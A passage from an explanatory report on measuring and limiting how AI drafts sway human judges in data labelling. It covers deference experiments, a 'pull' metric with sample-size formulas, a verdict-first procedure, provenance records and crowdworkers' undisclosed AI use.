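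This is a fair argument for showing people AI suggestions at some stage, at least in tasks where they overlook things. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the expert worked on a subset chosen for disagreement, where omissions are likely to be more common than in the full dataset. The expert was also analysing the model's errors, so the model's answers may have influenced the rulings.

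In *When Models Disagree* (2026), a single annotator labelled public comments alone, then revised the labels after seeing those of four models. The annotator first wrote that a proposal improved the health of "less-affluent people". After reading a passage that one model quoted as evidence, the annotator widened this to the health of the population, a framing that none of the models had used. On another comment, the annotator kept "food insecurity" although the models preferred "food access".

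A measurement should count moves to the AI's suggested answer separately from moves to some other answer, because not every change of mind is deference to the AI. The annotator who widened the label had learned something from the model's evidence without adopting its answer. These are only one person's revisions, so they can't show how often experts or anyone else defer to the AI.

### Defending a choice that someone else switched

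People may also endorse a verdict opposite to their own. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 crowdworkers to choose the better of two chatbot answers, 20 times each. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer alone and asked participants why they had chosen it. For each person, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. Wu's 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% treats the 200 swaps as independent, but each person contributed four, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

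The 91% result is less dramatic in light of the reasons people wrote. In 42 cases the reasons clearly drew on the rejected answer that had been swapped in, as when someone praised a list of steps that only that answer contained. In 69 cases they described the answer the person had actually chosen, and in 71 they were too vague to match to either ("Good response. I like it"). AI models did the initial sorting, with manual checks. Nine people who hadn't objected to any of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed something wrong and carried on. The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close calls.

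Even requiring people to write an explanation rarely led them to object, so an approval with a sentence of reasons attached is weak evidence that the approver would have reached the same verdict alone.

Wu's experiment used no AI drafts, so it doesn't measure their influence. The page presented the swapped answer as the person's own earlier choice, and people may check a machine's proposal more carefully than a record of what they just did. The swaps came after the person had chosen, so they didn't alter any verdicts. The page also hid the other answer, whereas professional annotation tools often keep both visible, which would make a swap easier to spot.

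### Whether the influence outlasts the task

If an AI draft affected only the judge's verdict on that item, a project could hide its drafts and keep using the same judges. Vicente and Matute found that volunteers repeated a simulated AI's errors after they stopped receiving its help, but tested them only moments later. Experiments on writing assistants and persuasion test whether AI can also change people's opinions, and how long the change lasts.

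In an early study, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some wrote with a language-model assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as assessed by 500 other people, and their answers to a survey afterwards. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that most participants didn't notice the bias, and that the team was still studying how long the effect lasted.

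Sterling Williams-Ceci, with Jakesch and others, followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes them in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in education while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases that supported it. Their attitudes were then nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without AI. The roughly 30% who accepted none of the phrases also shifted. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing shifted attitudes less.

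The second experiment used GPT-4 and measured opinions weeks beforehand, on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. People again moved towards the AI's position, while the control group didn't. Neither a warning about the bias before writing nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift. A different warning worked better in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, where a chatbot persuaded people less when they had read that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party. That warning gave people a partisan reason to distrust the chatbot, which a general notice in an annotation tool would not do.

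Williams-Ceci and her colleagues measured opinions only in the short term. A study of deliberate persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), followed people for much longer. Participants discussed a UK policy proposal in a text chat with either an AI instructed to persuade them or a human persuader, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In September 2026, five to ten months later, 2,782 of them rated the same proposals again.

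Among these people, the AI moved opinion by 12.9 points immediately after the chat, compared with a control chat on a neutral topic. By the follow-up, this effect had fallen to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment on charity donations, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

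Most of the influence of a single conversation seems to fade, though a small part may last for months. This is reassuring for a project that wants to recruit people who once discussed a topic with a chatbot, but less so for one whose judges approve AI drafts every day, because none of these experiments tested months of repeated exposure. The experiments also concern political opinions, while a labeller may pick up something different from a model, such as a stricter idea of what counts as offensive. And because Hackenburg and colleagues measured nothing between the end of the chat and the fifth month, a project can't use their results to decide whether a break of a day, a week or a month would be enough.

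### A three-group test of the draft's pull

How far an AI draft changes a person's judgment depends on the task, the model, the judges and the interface, so a team that uses AI drafts needs to measure the effect on its own task. It can take a sample of real items and randomly assign judges to three groups. The first group judges the items with no draft. The second sees the model's real drafts. The third sees altered drafts, in which the team has replaced the model's answer with a different one. Without the altered drafts, the team couldn't tell whether judges followed the real drafts because the answers were right or just because the model had suggested them.

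The pull of a draft is the rise in the suggested answer's share, divided by the share that could still move:

pull = (share choosing the answer when a draft suggests it − share choosing it unaided) / (1 − share choosing it unaided)

A pull of 0 means that the suggestion made no difference overall, and a pull of 1 means that everyone ended up on the suggested answer. A negative value means that people moved away from it. In this invented example, judges decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe, and the model's real draft calls it unsafe:

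| Group | Judges who choose "unsafe" | Judges who choose "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| No draft | 40% | 60% |
| Real draft: "unsafe" | 70% | 30% |
| Altered draft: "safe" | 25% | 75% |

The real draft raised the share of "unsafe" judgments from 40% to 70%, which is 30 of a possible 60 points, so its pull is 0.5. The altered draft raised the share of "safe" judgments from 60% to 75%, which is 15 of a possible 40 points, so its pull is about 0.38. If the judges had been checking the drafts carefully and the answer really was unsafe, the altered draft should have had little effect. A pull of 0.38 suggests that they would have followed almost any plausible draft much of the time.

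The table also gives a minimum for how many verdicts fail the reversal criterion, under which a verdict is a person's own only if an opposite draft wouldn't have changed it. "Unsafe" made up 70% of verdicts when the draft contained that verdict and 25% when it contained the opposite one. So at least 45% of judges would give whichever verdict was in the draft.

Some projects can get a similar figure by asking each person twice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot asked people whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, showed them a biased AI's answer and then let them change their own. People switched on 32.7% of trials where the AI disagreed with them, a pull of about 0.33, and on 0.3% where it agreed. This design needs fewer people, but it measures a draft's effect on someone who has already committed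 to an answer. A draft seen first may have a different effect.

The pull should be measured for individual judges, because majority votes can exaggerate it. In the experiment on New York conversations, the rise from 40% to between 81% and 87% corresponds to a pull of 0.68 to 0.78, but those percentages are based on majority votes. If every annotator had a 45% chance of choosing a suggested label unaided and a 70% chance after seeing it, majorities of five would choose it 41% and 84% of the time. The pull on the majority would be 0.73, compared with 0.45 for each annotator.

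If the real drafts come with an explanation, the altered drafts need an equally fluent one of similar length, or judges will spot them and the test will understate how much drafts sway judgments. Long explanations may be especially persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to replies of about 55 words instead of 294, sent at human speed, it became no more persuasive than the debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People's sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was inaccurate. A team that shows explanations could separately test showing the label alone.

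The judges shouldn't know in advance that some drafts are wrong, since that would make them more careful than usual, but the team should tell them afterwards. The team should keep verdicts made with altered drafts out of any real dataset, and run the test only where no decision about a real person depends on the result. Each judge should stay in one group, because someone who has seen drafts may still be influenced by them when judging items without drafts. To measure that influence, the team can bring all three groups back later and give them new items with no drafts.

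### How many judgments the test needs

A small test can easily miss a pull that matters. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation gives the number of judgments each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the suggested answer's share without a draft and p₂ its share with one. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 385 independent judgments per group, or 1,155 across the three groups. That rise is a pull of 10/60, or 0.17.

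Detecting the larger rise from 40% to 70% takes only about 40 judgments per group, but the resulting estimate would be very rough. A measured pull of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.77 with 40 judgments per group, and 0.41 to 0.59 with 385.

The sample size n is correct only if the judgments are independent. Judgments by the same person tend to resemble each other, so 20 verdicts from one judge contain less information than one verdict each from 20 judges. If each judge labels m items and verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of r, the team should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 items per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the 385 judgments per group become about 751, which requires 38 judges per group.

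Whether a pull of 0.17 is small enough to ignore depends on what the labels are for. A pull that size would raise a model's measured agreement with people from 70% to 75%, which could hide a real difference between two models. To detect a pull half as large, which would raise a 40% rate to 45%, a team would need about 1,530 independent judgments per group.

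## Collecting judgments before AI help and recording how each was made

A project can keep AI output from influencing its human judgments by collecting each judgment before showing the person any AI output about the item. It also has to store proof of that order, because the finished label doesn't show whether the person had already seen AI output.

### The verdict-first procedure

Forensic scientists have a similar rule, called linear sequential unmasking, in which an expert studies the evidence itself before seeing anything that suggests an answer. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert who examines the disputed document before looking at the suspect's handwriting. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Investigators later found that circular reasoning had contributed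 to the error, because examiners had read features of Mayfield's clear print into the poorer one from Madrid. The FBI laboratory responded partly by adopting a more linear approach, according to *Biased and Biasing*.

The same order works for AI drafts:

1. Generate the AI's draft and store it where the judge can't see it. Keep the judge's verdict from the AI too. As the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates, an AI that has read a person's opinion may be steered by it, and its agreement is then poor evidence that the person was right.
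2. Show the item and any source material the judge needs, without AI labels, scores or highlighting. Small cues matter. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* warns that a computer's match score can bias a fingerprint examiner, and describes a proposal to remove the scores and shuffle the list of candidates.
3. Ask for a verdict, a confidence rating and a short reason, then lock all three. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, participants made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale at this stage.
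4. Show the AI's help. The same experiment asked participants to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted, which checked that they had read its advice.
5. Ask for a second verdict and confidence rating, and store them in separate fields, even if nothing has changed.

The software should send the draft to the judge's computer only after it has saved the first verdict. If the page loads the draft earlier and only hides it, a curious judge may find it, and the log is no longer proof that the verdict came first.

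The first verdict must also be compulsory. If judges can skip it, they will probably skip the items they find hardest, and the baseline will contain too many easy ones. A "can't tell" option lets judges record that they have no view without leaving a gap in the data.

A judge who completes all five steps for one item before starting the next will have seen 99 drafts by the hundredth item. The judge still gives a first verdict on that item unaided, but the earlier drafts may have influenced it. A project can limit this influence by collecting first verdicts on a whole batch before showing any drafts.

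### Whether people defend their first answer

Collecting people's judgments before they see AI advice can also make them less likely to be misled by it. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups and gave them 12 classroom scenarios. One group chose a teaching plan and a rationale before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. A panel of experts judged half of the recommendations to be misleading. With misleading advice, 53.5% of final answers were correct in the judgment-first group and 37.3% in the AI-first group. With good advice, 65.2% and 66.2% were correct. That difference isn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest reduction in accuracy from judging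 first.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports a similar benefit in legal decisions. When the AI support was incorrect, people's judgments were closer to what the testimony indicated if they made them before receiving the support rather than after.

In the verdict-first group of Yan's experiment, misleading advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 10.3% of cases, and good advice turned a wrong answer into a correct one in 19.5%. These rates can't be calculated for the AI-first group, because its members saw the advice before recording their first answer.

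The main objection to the procedure is that people may defend an answer they have committed to, even when the AI is right. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eight of them made provisional diagnoses before seeing the AI's, and they later changed only 70 of 10,560. They switched to the AI's answer on about 5% of the findings where they had disagreed with it, compared with about a third of such trials in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these eight radiologists on 90%, so they probably missed some useful corrections.

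Other studies found much less stubbornness. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made their own diagnosis first then converged strongly on the AI's, and agreed with it more than those who worked alongside the AI from the start. In *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), people who could attempt two brain teasers before consulting ChatGPT raised their score from 38% to 67%, while those who had ChatGPT from the start scored 49%. The first attempt seems to have encouraged people to seek help, since that group used twice as many prompts per person. The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary work, because there were only two puzzles, ChatGPT was always right and participants could skip the first attempt.

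The studies differ in their tasks, experts and AI tools, so they don't show which of these caused the different results. The cause hardly matters for the baseline, which uses only the first verdict. Stubbornness is a problem when a project needs accurate second verdicts, or when it uses the change between verdicts to predict how much a draft would influence someone who saw it before judging.

### The alternative of separate groups

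A project can instead give some people drafts from the start and others none. This shows how people work with assistance when they haven't already committed to a judgment they might be reluctant to change, but it requires more people.

If c is the share of verdicts that move to the AI's answer after people see the draft, and d is the share that move away from it, a verdict-first test needs roughly this many pairs of verdicts:

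n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(c + d) − (c − d)²] / (c − d)²

Suppose that after people see the AI's answer, 12% of verdicts change to match it and 2% change away from it, so the share that match rises from 40% to 50%. A paired test needs about 102 before-and-after pairs, or 204 verdicts, to detect this rise. Comparing two separate groups requires about 385 verdicts per group, because differences between people add noise that cancels out when each person is compared with themselves. Both figures assume independent judgments.

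A second verdict also takes time, though perhaps less than expected. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output averaged 189 seconds per X-ray, and those who saw it immediately averaged 191. Individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The unaided and assisted groups need to work over the same period. If one works in March and the other in May, any difference between them could come from practice or from changes in who takes part. Randomly assigning AI help item by item avoids this problem, but then all the unaided verdicts come from people who have recently seen AI drafts.

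Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose assigning some people to constant help and some to none, while others start or stop receiving help at staggered times. Comparing people who have just lost the help with people who never had it measures prior exposure:

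effect of prior exposure = average unaided result after earlier help − average unaided result with no earlier help

Wang and Baiocchi define the result as the quality of the outcome, so a negative value suggests that people have lost skill. A baseline project could instead use agreement with the AI, and then a positive value would suggest that the AI still influenced people after its help ended. With five time periods, the staggered design has ten patterns of help, so it needs at least ten people, and in practice many more for a precise estimate. A small project with a fixed budget may do better with two groups that never mix.

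### What Google DeepMind's fact-checkers saw

The kind of help matters as well as its order, because some kinds influence people more than others. To study this at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to real users was accurate. A majority vote of three trained fact-checkers determined whether each sentence was counted as accurate.

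Their AI fact-checker broke a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict of the runs that met its format rules. They used the share of those runs that gave that verdict as the fact-checker's confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual crowdworkers on 75.1%. Majority votes of crowdworkers were more accurate than individuals but less accurate than the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on 60.5% and the crowd's majority vote on 71.3%. Using the crowd's verdict for these 280 sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

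The researchers then tested ten conditions, with a different group of about 72 people in each. One group had no AI help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two outputs that supported opposite verdicts. People saw the help together with the sentence, so the experiment tests the effect of the help's content, not its timing. The table gives results for the 280 low-confidence sentences.

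| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Verdict only | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Significantly lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower |
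| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

The other two conditions left out the AI's verdict. They raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, though the drop was not significant.

Over-reliance means following AI help to a wrong answer that the person would have avoided without it. Participants over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with reasoning or with a confidence score, even though the researchers had warned them it could be wrong. The published averages imply that people who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right on only about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.5% for people without help. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

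If every wrong rating counts as agreement with the AI's wrong verdict, these figures also give the pull of each kind of help, meaning the share of people who switched to the AI's answer among those who would not have given it without help. The pull of evidence with reasoning and a verdict was about 0.51 when the AI was right and 0.27 when it was wrong. For evidence alone, it was 0.28 when the AI was right and almost zero when it was wrong. Evidence alone was also the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences overall, from 67.3% to 73.3%.

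The contrast between evidence and verdicts is less clear than it looks, because at least one of the non-significant losses fell just short of statistical significance. For evidence alone, the standard errors reported for similar comparisons suggest that the study could have failed to detect a loss of about five percentage points.

The benefit also disappeared in a later round with the same pool of workers, when unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the full output with confidence lowered it to 70.0%. The workers may have improved with practice, or some weaker ones may have dropped out of the pool. In either case, help that works for new judges may be useless or harmful a few months later, so a project needs to repeat the test.

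### Why a project may need two streams

The case for giving people AI help is strong. When Jain and colleagues collected more evidence-assisted ratings for the low-confidence sentences and combined them with the AI's verdicts on the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, higher than the AI alone, the crowd alone or the AI combined with unaided people. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because some of the assisted workers may have taken part in the earlier experiments. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. Even so, using one unaided crowdworker per sentence would have left about a quarter of the labels wrong.

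People overseeing AI are likely to need more help from it over time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that supervising an AI becomes harder as its abilities move further beyond the supervisor's. Its plan for sufficiently powerful systems is to use AI in oversight rather than depend on people alone.

But the most accurate set of labels can be a poor check on the AI that helped make it. In the 91.3% set, the AI supplied the verdict for 1,638 of the 1,918 sentences, or 85%, so scoring the AI against that set would show perfect agreement on those sentences. The AI's apparent accuracy would be between 92% and 97%, depending on how often it and the assisted crowd were wrong together on the other 280. Its accuracy against the trained fact-checkers was 87.7%.

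A project can solve this by running two streams. People in the assisted stream use whatever help makes their labels most accurate, and those labels go into training or published results. People in the unaided stream judge a random sample of the same items without ever seeing AI drafts for the task. The sample has to include items on which the AI was confident, since its confident errors would otherwise go unchecked. It should also mix easy and hard items, and the judges shouldn't be told which are which, because knowing that the AI was unsure about an item could influence their judgment.

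The project shouldn't correct the unaided verdicts to match the assisted ones. When the two disagree, the assisted verdict will often be better, and an expert can settle the disagreement by rechecking the evidence. The unaided verdict is still useful as a record of what a person concluded without the AI. If a project can't find enough people for two streams, it can collect both kinds of verdict from the same judges with the verdict-first procedure, though this increases the judges' prior exposure to AI.

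### Choosing the evidence is also an influence

Evidence selected by an AI is not neutral, even when the verdict is removed, so the unaided stream should not use it. In the Google DeepMind study, the evidence came from a run of the AI that had reached the AI's majority verdict. The quotations were real, but the AI had chosen them while reaching that verdict. People never saw the verdict, but they moved towards it when it was right.

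In that study, the selection did no measurable harm, but it could do more harm on questions where both sides have plenty to quote. Suppose an AI is helping a judge decide whether a chatbot's answer about a strike is fair. It finds ten relevant passages, six critical of the union and four supportive, and shows the three it considers strongest. If all three are critical, the judge sees a one-sided case even though every quotation is accurate, and may call the answer fair when they would otherwise have found it biased against the union.

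A project can reduce this influence by letting judges run their own searches, or by asking the AI for the best evidence on each side. It can also randomly assign people different selections of evidence and compare their verdicts. It should store everything the AI retrieved, including the passages the AI left out, so that someone can check the selection later. Even with these precautions, verdicts that people reach with AI-selected evidence are not unaided and belong in the assisted stream.

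### The provenance record

A provenance record is stored with a judgment and lists who made it, when, what they had seen and what help they had. The example below is an invented judgment about a chatbot's advice on storing cooked rice.

| Field | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Identifier and exact version | Answer 0417, version 2 |
| Question | Wording, options and version of the guidelines | "Is this advice safe?" Safe, unsafe or can't tell; guidelines 3.1 |
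| Judge | Code name and relevant training | J112; food hygiene certificate |
| Prior exposure | Drafts seen for this task, and usual AI use | No drafts; uses a chatbot weekly |
| Material shown first | Everything on the screen before the first verdict | User's question and chatbot's answer |
| First verdict | Verdict, confidence from 1 to 7, and reason | Safe; 4; "It says to chill the rice within an hour" |
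| First timing | When the item opened and the verdict locked | 5 October 2026, 10:02:11 and 10:03:25 |
| Access to help | Hidden, optional or automatic; whether requested and received | Automatic; received at 10:03:27 |
| Content of help | Model, version, prompt, settings, full output, and whether the team altered it | Model M2; prompt P7; default settings; "Unsafe: it says the rice keeps for a week"; unaltered |
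| Second verdict | Verdict, confidence, reason and time | Unsafe; 6; "I missed the part about a week"; 10:04:02 |
| Outside help | Web searches, other people, other AI tools, language correction | None declared |
| Assurance | What supports each entry | Interface log for order and timing; declaration for outside help |

The "safe" verdict (grade 1 on the scale of help described earlier) goes into the baseline, and the "unsafe" verdict (grade 5) goes into the assisted stream. "Unsafe" is almost certainly the better answer, but the "safe" verdict shows that this judge missed the problem when working alone.

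Some of the fields cover details that are easy to lose. Yan used GPT-4 to draft the recommendations for the teaching experiment but did not archive the exact prompt or settings, and later had to reconstruct the instructions. Yan had kept the final texts, so the experiment was still usable, but nobody can generate new texts in exactly the same way.

The access field records separately whether a judge asked for AI help and whether they received it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), some rounds required participants to enter a four-character code within ten seconds to see an AI's advice, so a participant could ask for advice and not receive it. A judge who requests a draft but loses the connection before seeing it has still given an unaided verdict, but the request may be a sign of low confidence.

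Wang and Baiocchi point out that a project can also run an AI silently on unaided cases and save its recommendations. The project can then calculate agreement between the AI and the unaided judges without showing the judges the AI's answers.

The field for outside help should include a specific question about web searches. Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the results, and people may read it without thinking of it as using AI. Staff who correct a mistake in any field should add a dated entry and leave the original in place, because a record can't prove what the first verdict was once it has been overwritten.

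### What declarations, logs and supervised sessions prove

Most entries in the record rely on what the judge reported or what the software logged. The table compares four kinds of evidence, roughly ordered by how much assurance they give.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it can miss | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The judge stated what help they used | Lies, forgotten help and misunderstood questions | Low |
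| Interface log | The software saved the verdict before it sent the draft | Anything on another device or in another program | Low to moderate |
| Keystroke log | The judge typed, deleted or pasted the text in a certain pattern | AI answers that the judge retyped, and verdicts given by a click | High |
| Supervised session | The judge used no visible AI or other help during the session | Hidden devices, preparation beforehand and prior exposure | High, especially with video from the home |

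An interface log is the minimum for any project that claims to collect verdicts before AI help. The software already has the times when it saved the verdict and sent the AI draft, so keeping the log takes little extra work and reveals little about the judge. The log can't show whether the judge got help from AI on another device, such as a phone, so the project has to trust the judge's declaration or supervise the session.

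Keystroke logs are better evidence of how someone wrote a comment than of how they reached a judgment. A long comment that appears in one paste is worth asking the judge about, though they may have written it in another program. If the judge only clicks "safe" or "unsafe", the log contains almost nothing to analyse. Logs also record words that people deleted, and typing rhythm can help identify the typist. A project that wants this evidence can store summaries, such as the number of pasted characters, and delete the raw log after a fixed period.

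Supervision gives the strongest evidence of what happened during a session, but it is expensive and changes who takes part. People with caring duties, long journeys or a dislike of cameras may decline, which is a serious problem if the project wants to know what the public thinks. Being watched could also change people's answers, particularly on moral or political questions. Supervising a random subset is a reasonable compromise for many projects. If remote judges agree with a popular chatbot much more often than supervised judges do on the same items, the project has reason to investigate the remote labels. It should compare the people who accepted supervision with those who refused before attributing the difference to AI use.

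Each entry in the record needs its own level of assurance. In the rice example, the log is strong evidence that the judge answered before seeing the project's draft, but only the judge's word supports the claim that no other AI was involved. A single label such as "verified human" would hide that difference.

### Why a signed file history isn't enough

C2PA, a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, defines how to attach a signed history to a digital file. Software that creates or edits the file adds statements about what happened, such as which program made it or whether an AI tool generated part of it. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the file does, and signs the statements and the hash with a cryptographic key. Anyone can then check which key signed the history and whether the file has changed since.

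The signature doesn't prove that the statements are true, and even a true history of a file may not show whether a person or an AI reached the verdict in it. One of the two peer reviewers described earlier retyped a chatbot's answer. If that reviewer used a word processor that signs documents, the history would correctly show a person typing the text. The other reviewer used a chatbot only to correct the grammar, but that file might carry a note about AI editing. Someone who accepted only files without such notes would then keep the review with the chatbot's verdict and reject the one with a human verdict.

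Signatures are more useful for protecting the provenance record. A project can calculate a hash of all its first verdicts and give it to an outside organisation before releasing any drafts. If someone later changes a first verdict to match the AI's, the hash will no longer match. A matching hash proves that the project had those verdicts before the drafts went out, but not that the judges reached them alone.

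### Grading older data

Most existing datasets have no provenance record, and nobody can create one after the fact. A project can still sort older labels by what other evidence suggests about how they were made.

The best older data come with surviving software, instructions or logs that show what judges saw. If the annotation page had no field for suggestions and staff supervised the work, the labels are probably unaided, even if there is no record of how each one was made. If the page showed suggestions, the labels count as assisted unless the system saved a verdict from before the suggestion appeared.

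A date can also be good evidence that people worked without AI help. For example, ChatGPT can't have written the 2021 student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used. But the relevant date depends on the task. Annotation tools were suggesting labels from simpler models long before 2022, and translators and radiologists were already using AI tools. A project team should therefore find out when the people making a judgment first had access to an AI that could draft it. The team also needs the date of the judgment, because a dataset published in 2022 may include labels that someone revised in 2024.

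Labels with neither kind of evidence should stay in a group marked "unknown", even if their comments sound human or they disagree with today's models, because an older model may have drafted them. Selecting labels because they disagree with the AI would also bias any later comparison with the AI.

Unknown labels can still be informative if the project can put a limit on how many were approvals. Suppose that at most a share u of the labels were approvals of the tested model's drafts, and that all of those agree with the model. If M is the measured agreement, then

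lowest possible agreement among the other labels = (M − u) / (1 − u)

If measured agreement is 80% and at most 20% of the labels are approvals, the other judges agreed with the model at least 75% of the time. If up to half of the labels could be approvals, the minimum falls to 60%. When the range is too wide to support a decision, the project can collect new unaided verdicts on a random sample of the old items, with a full record of how each was made. For questions about values, a difference between the old and new verdicts might also mean that people have changed their minds.

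## Preventing undisclosed AI use by the people who judge

Project staff can hide their own AI drafts from judges, but they can't see a judge's phone or the other windows on the judge's screen. Published estimates of the share of people who secretly consult an AI range from a few per cent to almost half, mainly because researchers counted different things at different times.

### What the published rates measure

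The oldest figure dates from June 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written before ChatGPT existed, then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It gave 21 of them (46%) at least a 50% chance of being AI-written, and 15 (33%) at least a 98% chance. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence interval for the lower estimate runs from 20% to 45%.

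In a study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 34% of participants said they used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions (cited in Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*). The researchers gathered their data in summer 2024 on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. The figure includes only people willing to admit using AI, and it doesn't show how many of their answers involved it.

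Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. This count doesn't measure how much AI use each researcher found, so someone who spotted one suspicious answer among thousands counts the same as someone who discarded half a dataset. The survey's instructions didn't forbid using AI, and nine of the 155 researchers admitted using it to fill in parts of the survey.

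*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Their preprint, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), had described evident AI involvement in "up to 45% of submissions". That is a much stronger claim, because people also copy questions into a translator or paste answers they wrote in another program. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a classifier flagged 55% of summaries by Prolific workers who had copied text, compared with 9% of the others. Copying is therefore a useful warning sign of AI use, but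 it is often a false alarm.

These figures all come from tasks in which people had to write something, so they don't show how often people use AI for simple labelling. Summarising an abstract takes a person several minutes and a chatbot a few seconds. Someone labelling a short message "safe" or "unsafe" can often click the answer faster than they could paste the message into a chatbot, so they have less reason to cheat. But a judge who has to compare two long answers and check their facts has about as much to gain from AI as someone writing a summary. The studies also sampled crowdworkers and researchers, not the contractors who label data for AI developers, whose pay, training and supervision may differ.

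### Partial mediation, full delegation and spillover

Rilla and colleagues use the term "LLM pollution" for the involvement of large language models in online tasks meant to measure human responses. They distinguish three forms:

- **Partial mediation:** a person uses AI for some of the task, for example to translate the instructions, suggest ideas or improve the wording of an answer.
- **Full delegation:** an AI agent operates the browser, reads the study and answers everything, perhaps handing control back to a person when it meets a test for bots.
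- **Spillover:** the existence of AI changes how people behave even if they don't use it in the study.

AI use by human judges ranges from partial mediation to full delegation. Partial mediation may not affect the verdict, as when a chatbot only translates the question, but under full delegation the AI decides and there is no human verdict.

Spillover has several forms. Someone playing a cooperation game may suspect that their partner is a bot and behave less generously. Prior exposure to AI may influence later answers. People may also come to see AI help as normal even where the rules forbid it. Controls on AI use can make some of this worse, because honest participants who see a survey full of warnings and bot tests may infer that many others are cheating.

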